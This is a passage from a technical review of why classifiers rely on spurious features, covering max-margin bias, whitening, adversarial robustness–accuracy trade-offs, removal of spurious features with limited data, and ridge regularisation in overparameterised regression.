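- γ > C₂·√(d/k)

With probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the max-margin classifier then has γ·w_spu > w_core, so R is above 1 and the classifier gets at least half of new minority pictures wrong.

The proof compares the lengths of two kinds of classifier. The first kind ignores the core feature and memorises the minority, like the classifier in Sagawa and colleagues' proof. Its squared length here is about 4k/d + 1/γ². The second kind is any classifier with R ≤ 1, and its squared length is at least about 10k/d when d is much larger than k. The first kind is therefore shorter once γ is large enough.

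The formula for R leads to a similar condition. For a small minority and many more noise coordinates than training points, it gives approximately

R ≈ 1 / (4k/d + 1/γ²)

So R exceeds 1 when the classifier that memorises the minority is shorter than the core-only one, whose squared length is 1.

A corollary extends the theorem to data with fewer input dimensions than training points (d < n), but the constants make it very restrictive. The proof sets C₁ at about 5.6 million, so the minority must make up less than about one in 100 million training points.

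Puli and colleagues' experiment, described under the information explanation, used 300 inputs and about 100 minority points, which is far outside these conditions. The trained classifier got about 90% of new majority examples right and about 30% of new minority ones. They attribute this to the max-margin bias. However, a large-sample calculation for Gaussian noise shows that R is only about 0.1 for the max-margin classifier on such data. A classifier with R above 1 would need a squared length of about 1.6, compared with 1 for the core-only classifier.

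If that calculation is right, the classifier had not approached its limit after 50,000 passes through the data, even though its training loss was around 10⁻⁹. The larger scale would then still be responsible for the failure, but because gradient descent learns a large feature quickly and corrects the result slowly, not because of the limit it eventually reaches.

Weight decay did not solve the problem. In an experiment with 800 inputs, Puli and colleagues found that a very small penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, while larger penalties lowered it again. They suggest that a tighter limit on the weights strengthens the preference for the spurious feature because that feature needs less weight, as the sum of v_k²/ℓ_k would imply.

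### Equal margins as a remedy

Puli and colleagues' remedy of equal margins works on their task when there are fewer input coordinates than training points. The noise coordinates must then supply whatever part of the margin the two real features do not. This gives n equations, one per training point, with random coefficients and fewer than n unknown noise weights. They almost surely have no solution unless the two real features supply the full margin in both groups, so the spurious weight and the noise weights must all be zero.

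They tested four losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough:

- **σ-damp** multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, then applies logistic loss. The lowest loss is at a margin of about 1.28T, where T is a chosen constant. (The paper gives 0.278T, which is the margin after damping.)
- **σ-stitch** uses logistic loss up to a threshold and reverses its slope beyond that.
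- **marg-log** adds a penalty proportional to ln(1 + f(x)²).
- **Spectral decoupling (SD)**, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed earlier, adds a penalty proportional to f(x)².

The next table gives the worst-group accuracy of neural networks trained with these losses. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity. In each cell, the first number is for training settings chosen using group labels on the validation data, and the second is for settings chosen without them.

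| Loss | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| σ-damp | 78.6 / 74.8 | 79.4 / 70.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| marg-log | 78.2 / 77.9 | 82.8 / 74.2 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| SD | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

All four losses beat ordinary training on every dataset in both settings. However, each average comes from only two runs, and the result for ordinary training on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points when group labels were available. Changing only the learning rate and weight decay changed the result of ordinary training on CelebA by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think that large values of both keep margins from becoming unequal, so some of the gain may be available without a new loss.

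Lim and colleagues argue that the max-margin bias can't be the only major cause, because spurious features can still dominate when the loss controls margins. They attribute this to variance within the clusters. For squared loss, a larger cluster has more influence on the trained network only if the data vary within clusters.

This doesn't contradict Puli and colleagues' result, which requires an exact core feature. When the core feature is noisy, controlling margins can increase the classifier's use of the spurious feature. A strong SD penalty keeps all outputs near zero, where logistic loss is nearly quadratic, so the weights approach the least-squares direction. In the running example with two features and unlimited data, this raises R from 1.10 towards 2.22.

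### Whitening and its theorem

Whitening changes the data instead of the loss. It sets every ℓ_k to 1, which removes the preference for large eigenvalues. Whitening and SD are closely related. Holstege and colleagues show that the max-margin classifier on whitened data minimises the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or more. They also show that, for a linear model on centred data, one version of SD is exactly ridge-penalised logistic regression on whitened inputs.

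Their Theorem 1 assumes equal noise variance σ² in the two real features, balanced labels, and a ratio N/n that approaches a constant above 1 as both grow. After whitening with the empirical covariance matrix, the max-margin weights, converted back to the original units, approach

w_core → (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

w_spu → ρσ² / (γ·((1 + σ²)² − ρ²))

These are the least-squares weights for unlimited data, so R doesn't depend on γ. In the synthetic test the weights are about 0.973 and 0.004, which gives the R of about 0.02 mentioned earlier.

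However, when N > n, the whitened classifier is the minimum-norm interpolator of the original data, as we have seen. It gives every training point a margin of exactly 1, and gradient descent on squared loss, started from zero, would reach it without whitening.

For logistic loss, whitening therefore replaces the max-margin classifier with this interpolator. When both real features are free of noise and N is much larger than n, the two are already the same, so whitening changes nothing and R stays at 0.85 for γ = 5 and λ = 0.4.

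This effect does not appear in the theorem's limit because σ_noise stays fixed while n grows, so λ goes to zero. The penalty on the two real weights then vanishes, and the scale of the spurious feature no longer matters, even without whitening.

In the synthetic test, with 2,000 noise coordinates and 1,000 training points, λ is far from zero even after the correction for finite N halves it to 0.2. The interpolator's R is about 0.44, about 20 times the theorem's limit. A large-sample calculation gives an R of about 0.69 for the unwhitened max-margin classifier. Minority error is about 7% for the interpolator and 22% for the max-margin classifier. At this size, whitening with the empirical covariance should therefore help considerably but leave most of the reliance on the spurious feature.

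Whitening can do more when there are fewer inputs than training points. Holstege and colleagues prove that it then gives the core-only classifier if the core feature is exact, because no other weights produce equal margins. But when the classifier can't separate the data and training has no penalty, logistic regression has a single best solution whatever the units, so whitening again makes no difference.

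### What the shrinkage estimator adds

For their main synthetic results, Holstege and colleagues replaced the empirical covariance matrix of Theorem 1 with a shrinkage estimator, which keeps the eigenvectors but adjusts each eigenvalue to better estimate the true covariance. With this estimator, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect for N < n and well above that of ordinary training for larger N.

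The adjustment matters most when N is close to n. Some noise directions then have almost no variance in the training data, and empirical whitening greatly inflates them. The classifier uses these directions to fit the labels and performs poorly on new data. The same problem appears in Theorem 1, where the length of the noise weights grows without limit as N/n approaches 1.

When N > n, the estimator only rescales directions that the training data already span, so it can't change the interpolator. Any advantage of shrinkage over empirical whitening in this case must therefore come from allowing the training margins to differ rather than from making them equal.

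### Whitening on image and text benchmarks

Holstege and colleagues also whitened the outputs of fine-tuned neural networks and then trained a ridge-penalised logistic regression on the whitened outputs. On Waterbirds, whitening with the shrinkage estimator raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing. It also gave a significant improvement on CelebA. The choice of covariance estimator made little difference here, as shrinkage was slightly but not significantly better on both datasets.

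Theorem 1 doesn't cover these results. The image network produces 2,048 coordinates, fewer than the number of training pictures in either dataset, so this isn't the N > n case where whitening only recovers the interpolator. The ridge result is more relevant: unless the data are whitened, the penalty is larger for directions with small eigenvalues. The trained classifiers are consistent with this result, since ordinary training aligned them with the directions with the largest eigenvalues and whitening moved them towards directions with much smaller ones.

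The results for standardisation fit this explanation less well. Standardisation, which gives each coordinate variance 1 but leaves the correlations in place, also made the classifiers less "simple". But on Waterbirds, whitening beat standardisation by 23.6 points, so standardisation did about 10 points worse than no preprocessing, possibly because it enlarges coordinates that contain mostly noise and so makes memorising easier. In the synthetic model with N = 2n, standardising the noise coordinates would raise λ from 0.4 to 2.

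Whitening produced little change in worst-group accuracy, and no significant gain, on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word, which is more common in contradictions. Whitening made the classifier rely on less "simple" features here too, but Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a "simple" feature and may be needed for the task. They acknowledge that their method assumes the features with large eigenvalues are spurious. If the core feature has the larger scale, the max-margin preference favours it, and whitening removes that advantage.

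## Must accuracy be given up to avoid the spurious feature?

In the running example, ignoring the background lowers accuracy on the training mix, but it would not if the shape reading were exact. Much of the argument about which case is typical comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier fail.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that a classifier sometimes cannot both resist such changes and be highly accurate, however much training data it has. Their proof uses a model that reduces to two features.

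### Weak features that add up

The label y is again +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier receives one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_(d+1), given y, each follow N(ηy, 1)

The number η is small, on the order of 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak feature predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time. The average of all the weak features follows N(ηy, 1/d), so its noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. We can therefore treat the data as having two features, x₁ and this average. At p = 0.95, the average predicts the label much better than x₁ does.

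Standard accuracy is the share of ordinary test examples a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an adversary who knows the label can change each feature by up to ε. An adversary with ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature, which moves their average from around ηy to around −ηy. This change is small for any single weak feature but equals six standard deviations of the average. It is far too small to change the sign of x₁.

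Unlike the background in the cow pictures, the weak features have the same relation to the label in training and testing, and they mislead the classifier only if someone tampers with them. The link between cows and grass can weaken simply because the pictures come from another country. The effect on the classifier is similar, though, because an attacked example has the average of its weak features centred on the wrong label, like the background in a minority picture. In the two-feature model, training has κ = 1 and the attack sets κ to 0.

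### The bound on robust accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues prove (Theorem 2.1) that any classifier, linear or not, with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p) against an adversary with ε ≥ 2η.

1. Let α be the classifier's error rate on ordinary examples where x₁ is right, and β its error rate where x₁ is wrong. Its standard error is pα + (1 − p)β, which is at most δ.
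2. The adversary subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves x₁ alone. The weak features now have exactly the distribution that they have in the other class.
3. An attacked +1 example with x₁ = +1 therefore looks just like an ordinary −1 example whose x₁ is wrong. Whenever the classifier would mislabel the ordinary example, it gets the attacked one right. Over both classes, its accuracy on attacked examples with the right x₁ is β.
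4. The same argument gives an accuracy of α on attacked examples with the wrong x₁. Robust accuracy is therefore at most pβ + (1 − p)α.
5. Since p is at least ½, (1 − p)α is at most p²α/(1 − p). The sum is then at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error, which gives the bound.

For p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ:

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
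| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

A classifier that uses only x₁ achieves the accuracies in the first row. Those in the other rows can nearly be achieved too when the average is almost never wrong. For example, suppose a classifier follows x₁ in a random fifth of the cases where the two features disagree, and follows the average in the rest. It has about 99% standard accuracy and 19% robust accuracy.

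The most accurate classifier adds the log-odds from the two features. With the numbers above, the average typically contributes 18 and x₁ contributes only ln 19 ≈ 2.9. This classifier is right on 99.95% of ordinary examples and on about 0.6% of attacked ones.

In Theorem 2.2, Tsipras and colleagues consider a soft-margin classifier trained on this distribution. Training minimises the average of max(0, 1 − m) over margins m, plus a ridge penalty chosen so that the weight vector has length 1. If η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975, the classifier's standard accuracy is above 99% and its robust accuracy is below 1%. The proof first shows by symmetry that all the weak features get the same weight. It then compares the loss of a classifier that puts most of its weight on x₁ with the loss of one that ignores x₁. The classifier that relies on x₁ has a large loss on the examples where x₁ is wrong, and when these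 make up at least 2.5% of examples, the one that ignores x₁ has the lower loss.

Instead of the ordinary loss, adversarial training minimises the loss after the adversary's worst permitted change. On this distribution it removes all weight from the weak features, because after the attack they point to the wrong label on average. The resulting classifier's standard accuracy and robust accuracy are both p.

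The paper also reports results for neural networks on image data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training against changes of up to 8/255 of the pixel range raised robust accuracy from 0% to 41.9% but lowered standard accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. On handwritten digits, with changes limited to 0.1, it raised robust accuracy from 29.5% to 95.1% without lowering standard accuracy. The loss in standard accuracy therefore varies greatly with the data and the size of the attack.

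### An exact core feature removes the conflict

The theorem requires p to be below 1. As p approaches 1, the bound stops restricting anything, and at p = 1 the classifier that uses only x₁ is right on every example, attacked or not. When p is below 1, using x₁ alone lowers standard accuracy by at most 1 − p, which is 5 percentage points at p = 0.95 and 1 point at p = 0.99.

The dispute is therefore about whether real data contain a robust feature that is also fully predictive. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues point out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) that researchers usually choose changes too small for people to notice. People label the changed images as accurately as the originals, so an accurate and robust classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that people are less accurate than the best models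 on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even where a perfectly accurate, robust classifier exists, current models may get some of their accuracy from brittle features and would lose that accuracy under adversarial training.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, make a geometric case against the trade-off. They call a distribution r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, and prove that such a distribution always has a classifier that is perfectly accurate and also robust to changes of size r. For two classes, the classifier takes the sign of

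f(x) = [distance from x to the −1 class − distance from x to the +1 class] / (2r)

For an example in the +1 class, the first distance is at least 2r and the second is zero, so f is at least 1. Moving the example by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so f changes by less than 1 and stays positive.

They then measured separation in four image datasets, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups part of a large photograph collection into a few broad classes.

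| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to another class in training data | Smallest distance between classes in training data | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack size once a few duplicates and very noisy images are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off on such images isn't intrinsic. They object that Tsipras and colleagues' distribution isn't separated, because x₁ is sometimes wrong and the Gaussian features can take any value.

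Yang and colleagues' measurements are weaker evidence than they look, because a finite sample from Tsipras and colleagues' own distribution would pass the same test. For example, with d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and 10,000 examples of each class, there are so many noisy features that every pair of examples from opposite classes almost certainly differs by more than 4 in at least one of them. That is over 60 times the attack size of 0.06. Yet Tsipras and colleagues' theorem rules out a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust on new examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds for the whole distribution only if the measured images represent it well.

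They also say that the theorem requires attacks as large as the distance between the class means, whereas typical attacks on images are much smaller than the measured separation. But that separation is between individual images, which can be far apart even if the means of their classes are close.

### A cost that comes from limited data

Raghunathan and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy differently: a perfect robust predictor exists, but training fails to find it. They study linear regression without noise, where training selects the minimum-norm interpolator. Adversarial training adds variants of the training examples, and these can raise the error on ordinary test data even though they are correctly labelled.

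A small case of their three-feature example shows how. Let the true weights be (4, 0, 4), and let the only training input be (0, 0, 1), with label 4. The shortest weight vector that fits this input is (0, 0, 4). Now add the variant (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is also 4. The shortest weight vector that fits both inputs is (2, 2, 4). The first weight has moved closer to its true value of 4, but the second has moved from its true value of 0 to 2.

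Whether the addition raises the test error depends on how much each feature varies in the test data. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first two have variances 1 and 9, the average squared error is 4² · 1 = 16 before the addition and 2² · 1 + 2² · 9 = 40 after it. Their Theorem 1 gives the general condition. If all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, correctly labelled additions never raise the error, because the test error then treats all the weights equally, as does the length that training minimises.

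They study robust self-training as a remedy. This method uses an ordinary classifier to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, then trains a second model to match those labels even when an adversary perturbs the inputs. They prove that, in their noiseless linear setting with unlimited unlabelled data, the second model's standard error never exceeds the first's, and its robust error equals its standard error.

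On CIFAR-10, robust self-training recovered more than half of the standard accuracy lost to adversarial training. Ordinary training had 95.2% standard and 0.8% robust accuracy, and adversarial training had 87.3% and 45.8%. Robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images reached 91.8% and 58.5%, which reduced the loss in standard accuracy from 7.9 to 3.4 points. When the adversary could only rotate and shift the images, adversarial training did not lower standard accuracy. It reached 95.0%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training and 95.8% for robust self-training.

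Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the lost accuracy comes from poor generalisation. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of the unmodified training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap between training and test accuracy. On SVHN, the best standard accuracy of a robustly trained network rose to 95.2%, compared with 96.7% for ordinary training with dropout. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding figures were 86.4% and 93.9%, so most of the accuracy loss remained. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise identifies the difficulty as learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

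The loss of accuracy has persisted in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers, published up to 2024, with ordinary classifiers. Where published results for the same network architecture were available, the robust models' standard accuracy was lower by an average of 4.0 points on the easiest of four benchmarks and 14.0 points on the hardest. A robust model beat the result for its own or a closely related architecture in only two cases, each time by about 0.4 points. The comparison doesn't hold the rest of the training procedure fixed, so it gives only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost to robustness. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still described the trade-off as hard to handle.

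A persistent gap could have two causes. The robust features may be insufficient, as in Tsipras and colleagues' model, or they may be sufficient but current training methods can't learn them from the available data. The gains from unlabelled images and dropout suggest that the second cause accounts for at least part of the gap.

### Removing a spurious feature from noiseless data

Limited data can have the same effect on spurious correlations. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that deleting the spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the core features determine the label exactly.

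The paper's smallest example is a regression with two core features, z₁ and z₂. The target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, which adds no information beyond the core features. The only training example is z = (1, 0), with s = 1 and y = 2. Because z₂ is 0 there, the example doesn't show how y depends on z₂.

A model without s has the minimum-norm weights (2, 0). A model with s can split the work between z₁ and s, with a weight of 1 on each. This is the same preference for short weight vectors that gave half the output to the grass in the single picture of a cow. Replacing s by z₁ + αz₂ turns the second model's prediction into

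z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂

The model that uses s has an implicit weight of α on z₂, and the model without s has a weight of 0. The true weight is 2, so removing s increases the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. If z₂ has variance 1 in the test data, the average squared error without s is 4. With s, it is 1 for α = 1, but 9 for α = −1. Using s implicitly assigns weights to directions that the training data didn't cover, which can lower or raise the test error.

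Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 gives the general condition. Let θ be the true core weights, β the weights that produce s from the core features, and w the minimum-norm weight on s. Both models are correct in the directions that the training data cover. In the other directions, the model without s has zero weights and the model with s has weights wβ. Removing s therefore increases the error exactly when wβ is closer to θ than zero is in these directions, with each direction weighted by how much the test data vary along it.

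Different groups can thus gain and lose from the same removal. Khani and Liang illustrate this with three core features, θ = (2, 2, 2), β = (1, 2, −2), and a single training example z = (1, 0, 0). Using s gives implicit weights of (2, 2, −2). For a group in which z₂ varies with variance 1 and z₃ is zero, removing s raises the error from 0 to 4. For a group in which only z₃ varies, it lowers the error from 16 to 4. (The paper's printed condition for this example is wrong. Removal lowers the error when the variance of z₂ plus twice its covariance with z₃ is less than three times the variance of z₃.)

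Unlike in the case of two features and unlimited data, balancing the data doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore s. Take four training examples, one for each combination of s = ±1 and y = ±1, with perpendicular core vectors whose squared length is 1 where s = y and 4 where s = −y. The minimum-norm weight on s is then 3/7, although s and y are independent in the data. The examples with short core vectors need larger core weights, so using s reduces the norm of the core weights for those examples by more than it increases the norm for the others. The imbalance is in the core features, as with a geometric skew.

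A model that uses s is still vulnerable if s changes while the core features stay the same. Khani and Liang prove that, if s can take any value in a wide enough range, the model with s always has a higher worst-case error than the model without it. Accuracy therefore trades off against robustness even though the core features determine the target exactly.

They tested the effect on three datasets. In Double-MNIST, the label is the left digit of a pair, and the right digit comes from the same class in 90% of the pairs. In the CelebA task, the label is whether a celebrity wears lipstick, and the spurious feature is earrings. The third task is to detect toxic comments, with words for demographic groups as the spurious features. They trained each model on only 500 or 1,000 labelled examples and averaged the accuracies over 50 runs.

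| Test data | With spurious feature | Without it | Without it, plus self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, all | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Same digits | 96.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Different digits | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| CelebA, all | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Earrings only | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Toxic comments, all | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

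Removing the spurious feature lowered accuracy by about one point or less on average, while accuracy on some groups changed by more than 25 points. The Double-MNIST results also fit the information explanation. A network trained on 1,000 examples can't classify every left digit reliably, so the right digit adds information.

The last column is for a version of robust self-training. The model with s labels a set of unlabelled examples, and a new model without s learns to reproduce these labels. In the two-feature example, the new model ends up with weights (2, α), so it makes the same predictions without s as an input. Khani and Liang prove that this holds generally in their linear setting, given enough unlabelled data. Self-training keeps whatever accuracy the spurious feature added and removes the direct dependence on s. But it also keeps the first model's bad guesses, and on Double-MNIST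 it lost most of the improvement on pairs with different digits.

### Tuning a ridge penalty for test accuracy

A trade-off can also arise when there are more training examples than features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies ridge regression with d core and d spurious coordinates, all Gaussian. The target is a weighted sum of the core coordinates plus independent noise. The spurious coordinates correlate with the core ones but add no information about the target once the core ones are known.

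To measure spurious reliance, they replace an example's core coordinates with those of an unrelated example and keep its spurious coordinates. The measure, C, is the covariance between the model's output on this mixed example and the original example's target. C is zero for a model that ignores the spurious coordinates.

Their Proposition 5.3 describes how C and the test loss vary with the ridge strength λ, using large-sample formulas for both. It has three parts:

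- If 2d < n, the test loss first falls as λ rises from zero, and it rises once λ is large enough.
- If the core coordinates are also uncorrelated with variance 1, C is never negative, and it rises with λ up to some value λ_C.
- If 2d/n is also small enough, the λ with the lowest test loss lies between zero and λ_C, where C is positive and still rising.

Tuning the penalty strength λ for the best test loss on the training distribution also increases the model's reliance on the spurious features. Without a penalty, the spurious weights are zero on average, but label noise makes all the weights noisy. A penalty reduces this noise by shrinking the weights, but it also favours splitting a large core weight between correlated coordinates, which moves some weight to the spurious ones.

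To put numbers into the formulas, suppose each core coordinate has one spurious partner with correlation 0.8, all variances are 1, the squares of the true core weights sum to 1, the label noise has variance 1, and n = 20d.

| Ridge strength λ | Spurious weight / core weight | C | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.111 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 1.086 |
| 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.148 |
| 4.9 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 1.585 |

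The test loss is lowest near λ = 0.10, but C rises until λ = 0.57. Beyond that, C falls only because the penalty shrinks the model's whole output, and the spurious weight keeps growing relative to the core weight. In this example, the proposition's sufficient condition on 2d/n requires about 1,100 training examples per core coordinate, although the proposition's conclusion already holds with 20.

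This trade-off applies to a model that keeps both sets of coordinates and adjusts only λ. In the example, someone who knows which coordinates are spurious can delete them, which removes the reliance and also improves accuracy. The same formulas give a test loss of 1.050 for ridge regression on the core coordinates alone, which is lower than the loss at any λ with both sets.

### Which conditions force a trade-off

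With unlimited data and a model that can represent the best rule, the best predictor ignores the spurious feature, with no loss of accuracy, if that feature adds no information about the label once the core features are known. Otherwise, ignoring it lowers accuracy whenever its value changes which label is more probable. In the running example, this happens for shape readings between about −1.1 and 1.1, which about 52% of the pictures have. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, it happens when x₁ is wrong and the weak features together outweigh it.

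Noise therefore causes a trade-off that remains with unlimited data only if the spurious feature helps to correct for the noise. It helps with the core noise in the running example, but not with Bombari and Mondelli's label noise, which is independent of the spurious coordinates. As the data grow without limit and the number of coordinates stays fixed, the best ridge strength in their model goes to zero, and so does the reliance on the spurious coordinates.

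With limited data, removing the spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the core features determine the label exactly, as Khani and Liang's example shows. Whether it does depends on which directions the training data don't cover, and removal can also improve accuracy. When accuracy does fall, unlabelled data can recover some or all of the loss.

When skews or feature scale lead a classifier to use the spurious feature, avoiding that feature need not reduce accuracy. In Puli and colleagues' synthetic data, for example, using only the core feature would have raised accuracy on the minority without lowering it on the majority.

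## Is overparameterisation to blame?

Two of the papers discussed so far seem to disagree about whether to penalise the weights, but their results are compatible because their models have noise in different places and are trained with different losses. Sagawa and colleagues find that reweighted models do worse on the minority as they get larger, and that a stronger penalty on the weights improves them. Bombari and Mondelli find that regression without a penalty learns no spurious correlation on average, and that adding a penalty creates one.

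### Regression without a penalty

In Bombari and Mondelli's regression model from the last section, let θ* be the vector of true weights on the d core and d spurious coordinates. It has length 1 and is zero on the spurious coordinates. Training minimises the average squared error plus η times the squared length of the weights. Here η is the ridge strength that the last section called λ, and λ again means the effective ridge σ_noise²/n. C is again their measure of reliance on the spurious coordinates.

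Proposition 4.1 covers η = 0. Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs, and ε the vector of label noise. The least-squares weights are

θ̂ = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀ(Zθ* + ε) = θ* + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀε

The term θ* has zero weight on the spurious coordinates, and the other term averages to zero over the label noise, so the average of C is exactly zero. If n grows faster than d, then with high probability C is also close to zero for a single training set, at most of order ln d/√d.

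The inverse of ZᵀZ exists only if there are at least as many examples as coordinates. The proposition therefore says nothing about overparameterised models.

Theorem 1 covers η > 0, with Gaussian inputs and n proportional to d. For large d, C is close to

θ*ᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ*

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and P sets the core coordinates to zero. The number τ is the positive solution of

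1 − η/τ = (1/n) · tr[(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the purpose of computing C, the trained model behaves as if it had unlimited data and a penalty of τ, which is always larger than η.

The formula becomes simple if every coordinate has variance 1 and each core coordinate has one spurious partner, with correlation α. The problem then splits into d identical pairs. Relative to the true core weight, the weights in each pair are

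core: (1 − α² + τ)/D and spurious: ατ/D, with D = (1 + τ)² − α²

Multiplying the spurious weight by its coordinate's correlation with the core coordinate gives

C = α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²)

For α = 0.8, C is zero at τ = 0, peaks at 0.2 when τ = 0.6, and then falls.

### Too many coordinates act like a penalty

The equation for τ also applies when there are more coordinates than examples. As η goes to zero, its right-hand side must then equal 1. At τ = 0 it would equal 2d/n, which is above 1, so τ has to stay positive. For α = 0.8, the formulas give the following values without any explicit penalty:

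| Coordinates per example (2d/n) | τ | Spurious weight / core weight | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 2.44 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

An overparameterised regression therefore uses the spurious coordinates. The cause is the preference for short weight vectors in directions that the training data don't cover, as in Khani and Liang's noiseless examples.

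In this table a larger model also has more core and spurious coordinates to learn from. Bombari and Mondelli use random features to vary the model's size while keeping the data fixed. Each of the p features is φ(v·z), where z is the input, v is a random vector and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. Training sets only the weights on these features. They had found that an overparameterised two-layer neural network kept C well above zero with almost no penalty, although Proposition 4.1 might suggest otherwise.

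The function φ has a linear part, with coefficient μ₁, and a nonlinear remainder, whose mean square is μ̃². Their Theorem 2 says that when p is much larger than n, the model's prediction on a new input is close to that of linear regression with the penalty

η_eff = (2d/μ₁²) · (μ̃²/n + η/p)

The proof uses the inner products between the feature vectors of the training points. The nonlinear remainders of different points are nearly orthogonal. After division by p, they therefore add μ̃² to each point's inner product with itself and almost nothing to the inner products between different points. In Sagawa and colleagues' model, the noise coordinates add σ_noise² in the same way. The nonlinear part of the features thus lets the model memorise individual points, and this has the effect of a ridge penalty.

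Only the term with η depends on p, so making a very large model larger weakens the explicit penalty and leaves the rest unchanged. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, Bombari and Mondelli estimate that the penalty without any explicit ridge is about 0.05 for tanh and about 0.005 for a function with a weaker nonlinear part. In the paired example with α = 0.8, the ratio of spurious to core weight is 0.14 under the first penalty and 0.02 under the second. If we add an explicit ridge of η = 1 to the tanh model and assume the formula holds, the ratio is 0.30 with 20,000 features and 0.16 with 200,000.

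Moving from plain linear regression to a large random-feature model creates some reliance on the spurious coordinates, but making that model even larger doesn't increase the reliance and can reduce it.

### Noise in the label and noise in the core feature

In the paired example, the ratio of spurious to core weight is ατ/(1 − α² + τ). This is the formula for R from the section on memorisation, with ρ = α, λ = τ, γ = 1 and no noise in either feature. If the core feature has noise, the formula is

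R = ρ(σ_core² + λ) / (1 − ρ² + λ)

so we can compare the two papers' assumptions directly, here for ordinary least squares with ρ = 0.8:

| Ridge λ | R, exact core feature | R, core noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Label noise doesn't appear in the formula because, unlike core noise, it is nothing that the spurious feature can help correct.

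A ridge raises R if the core noise variance is below 1 − ρ² (0.36 here) and lowers it if the variance is above that. Bombari and Mondelli's conclusion that regularisation creates the spurious weight is thus correct for their data, but not for the running example, where a ridge reduces R, though never below 0.8.

### Losing the group weights

The ridge has almost no effect in Sagawa and colleagues' theorem, because one of the theorem's conditions, σ_noise² ≤ n_maj/600², limits λ to at most 1/360,000. With their majority of 2,000 to 1, a core noise variance of 1 and no spurious noise, R for the minimum-norm interpolator is 500 at λ = 0 and 499 at the largest allowed λ. If the core feature were exact, R would be about 0.001.

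The harm comes from losing the group weights, which would otherwise bring R to zero. This fits the experiments, where only the reweighted models got worse with size, while models trained the ordinary way did badly at every size. Large models did better than small ones when the groups were balanced or the spurious signal was removed.

Overparameterisation can still cause reliance under ordinary training when λ is large, as in Holstege and colleagues' synthetic test.

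### Model size under ordinary training

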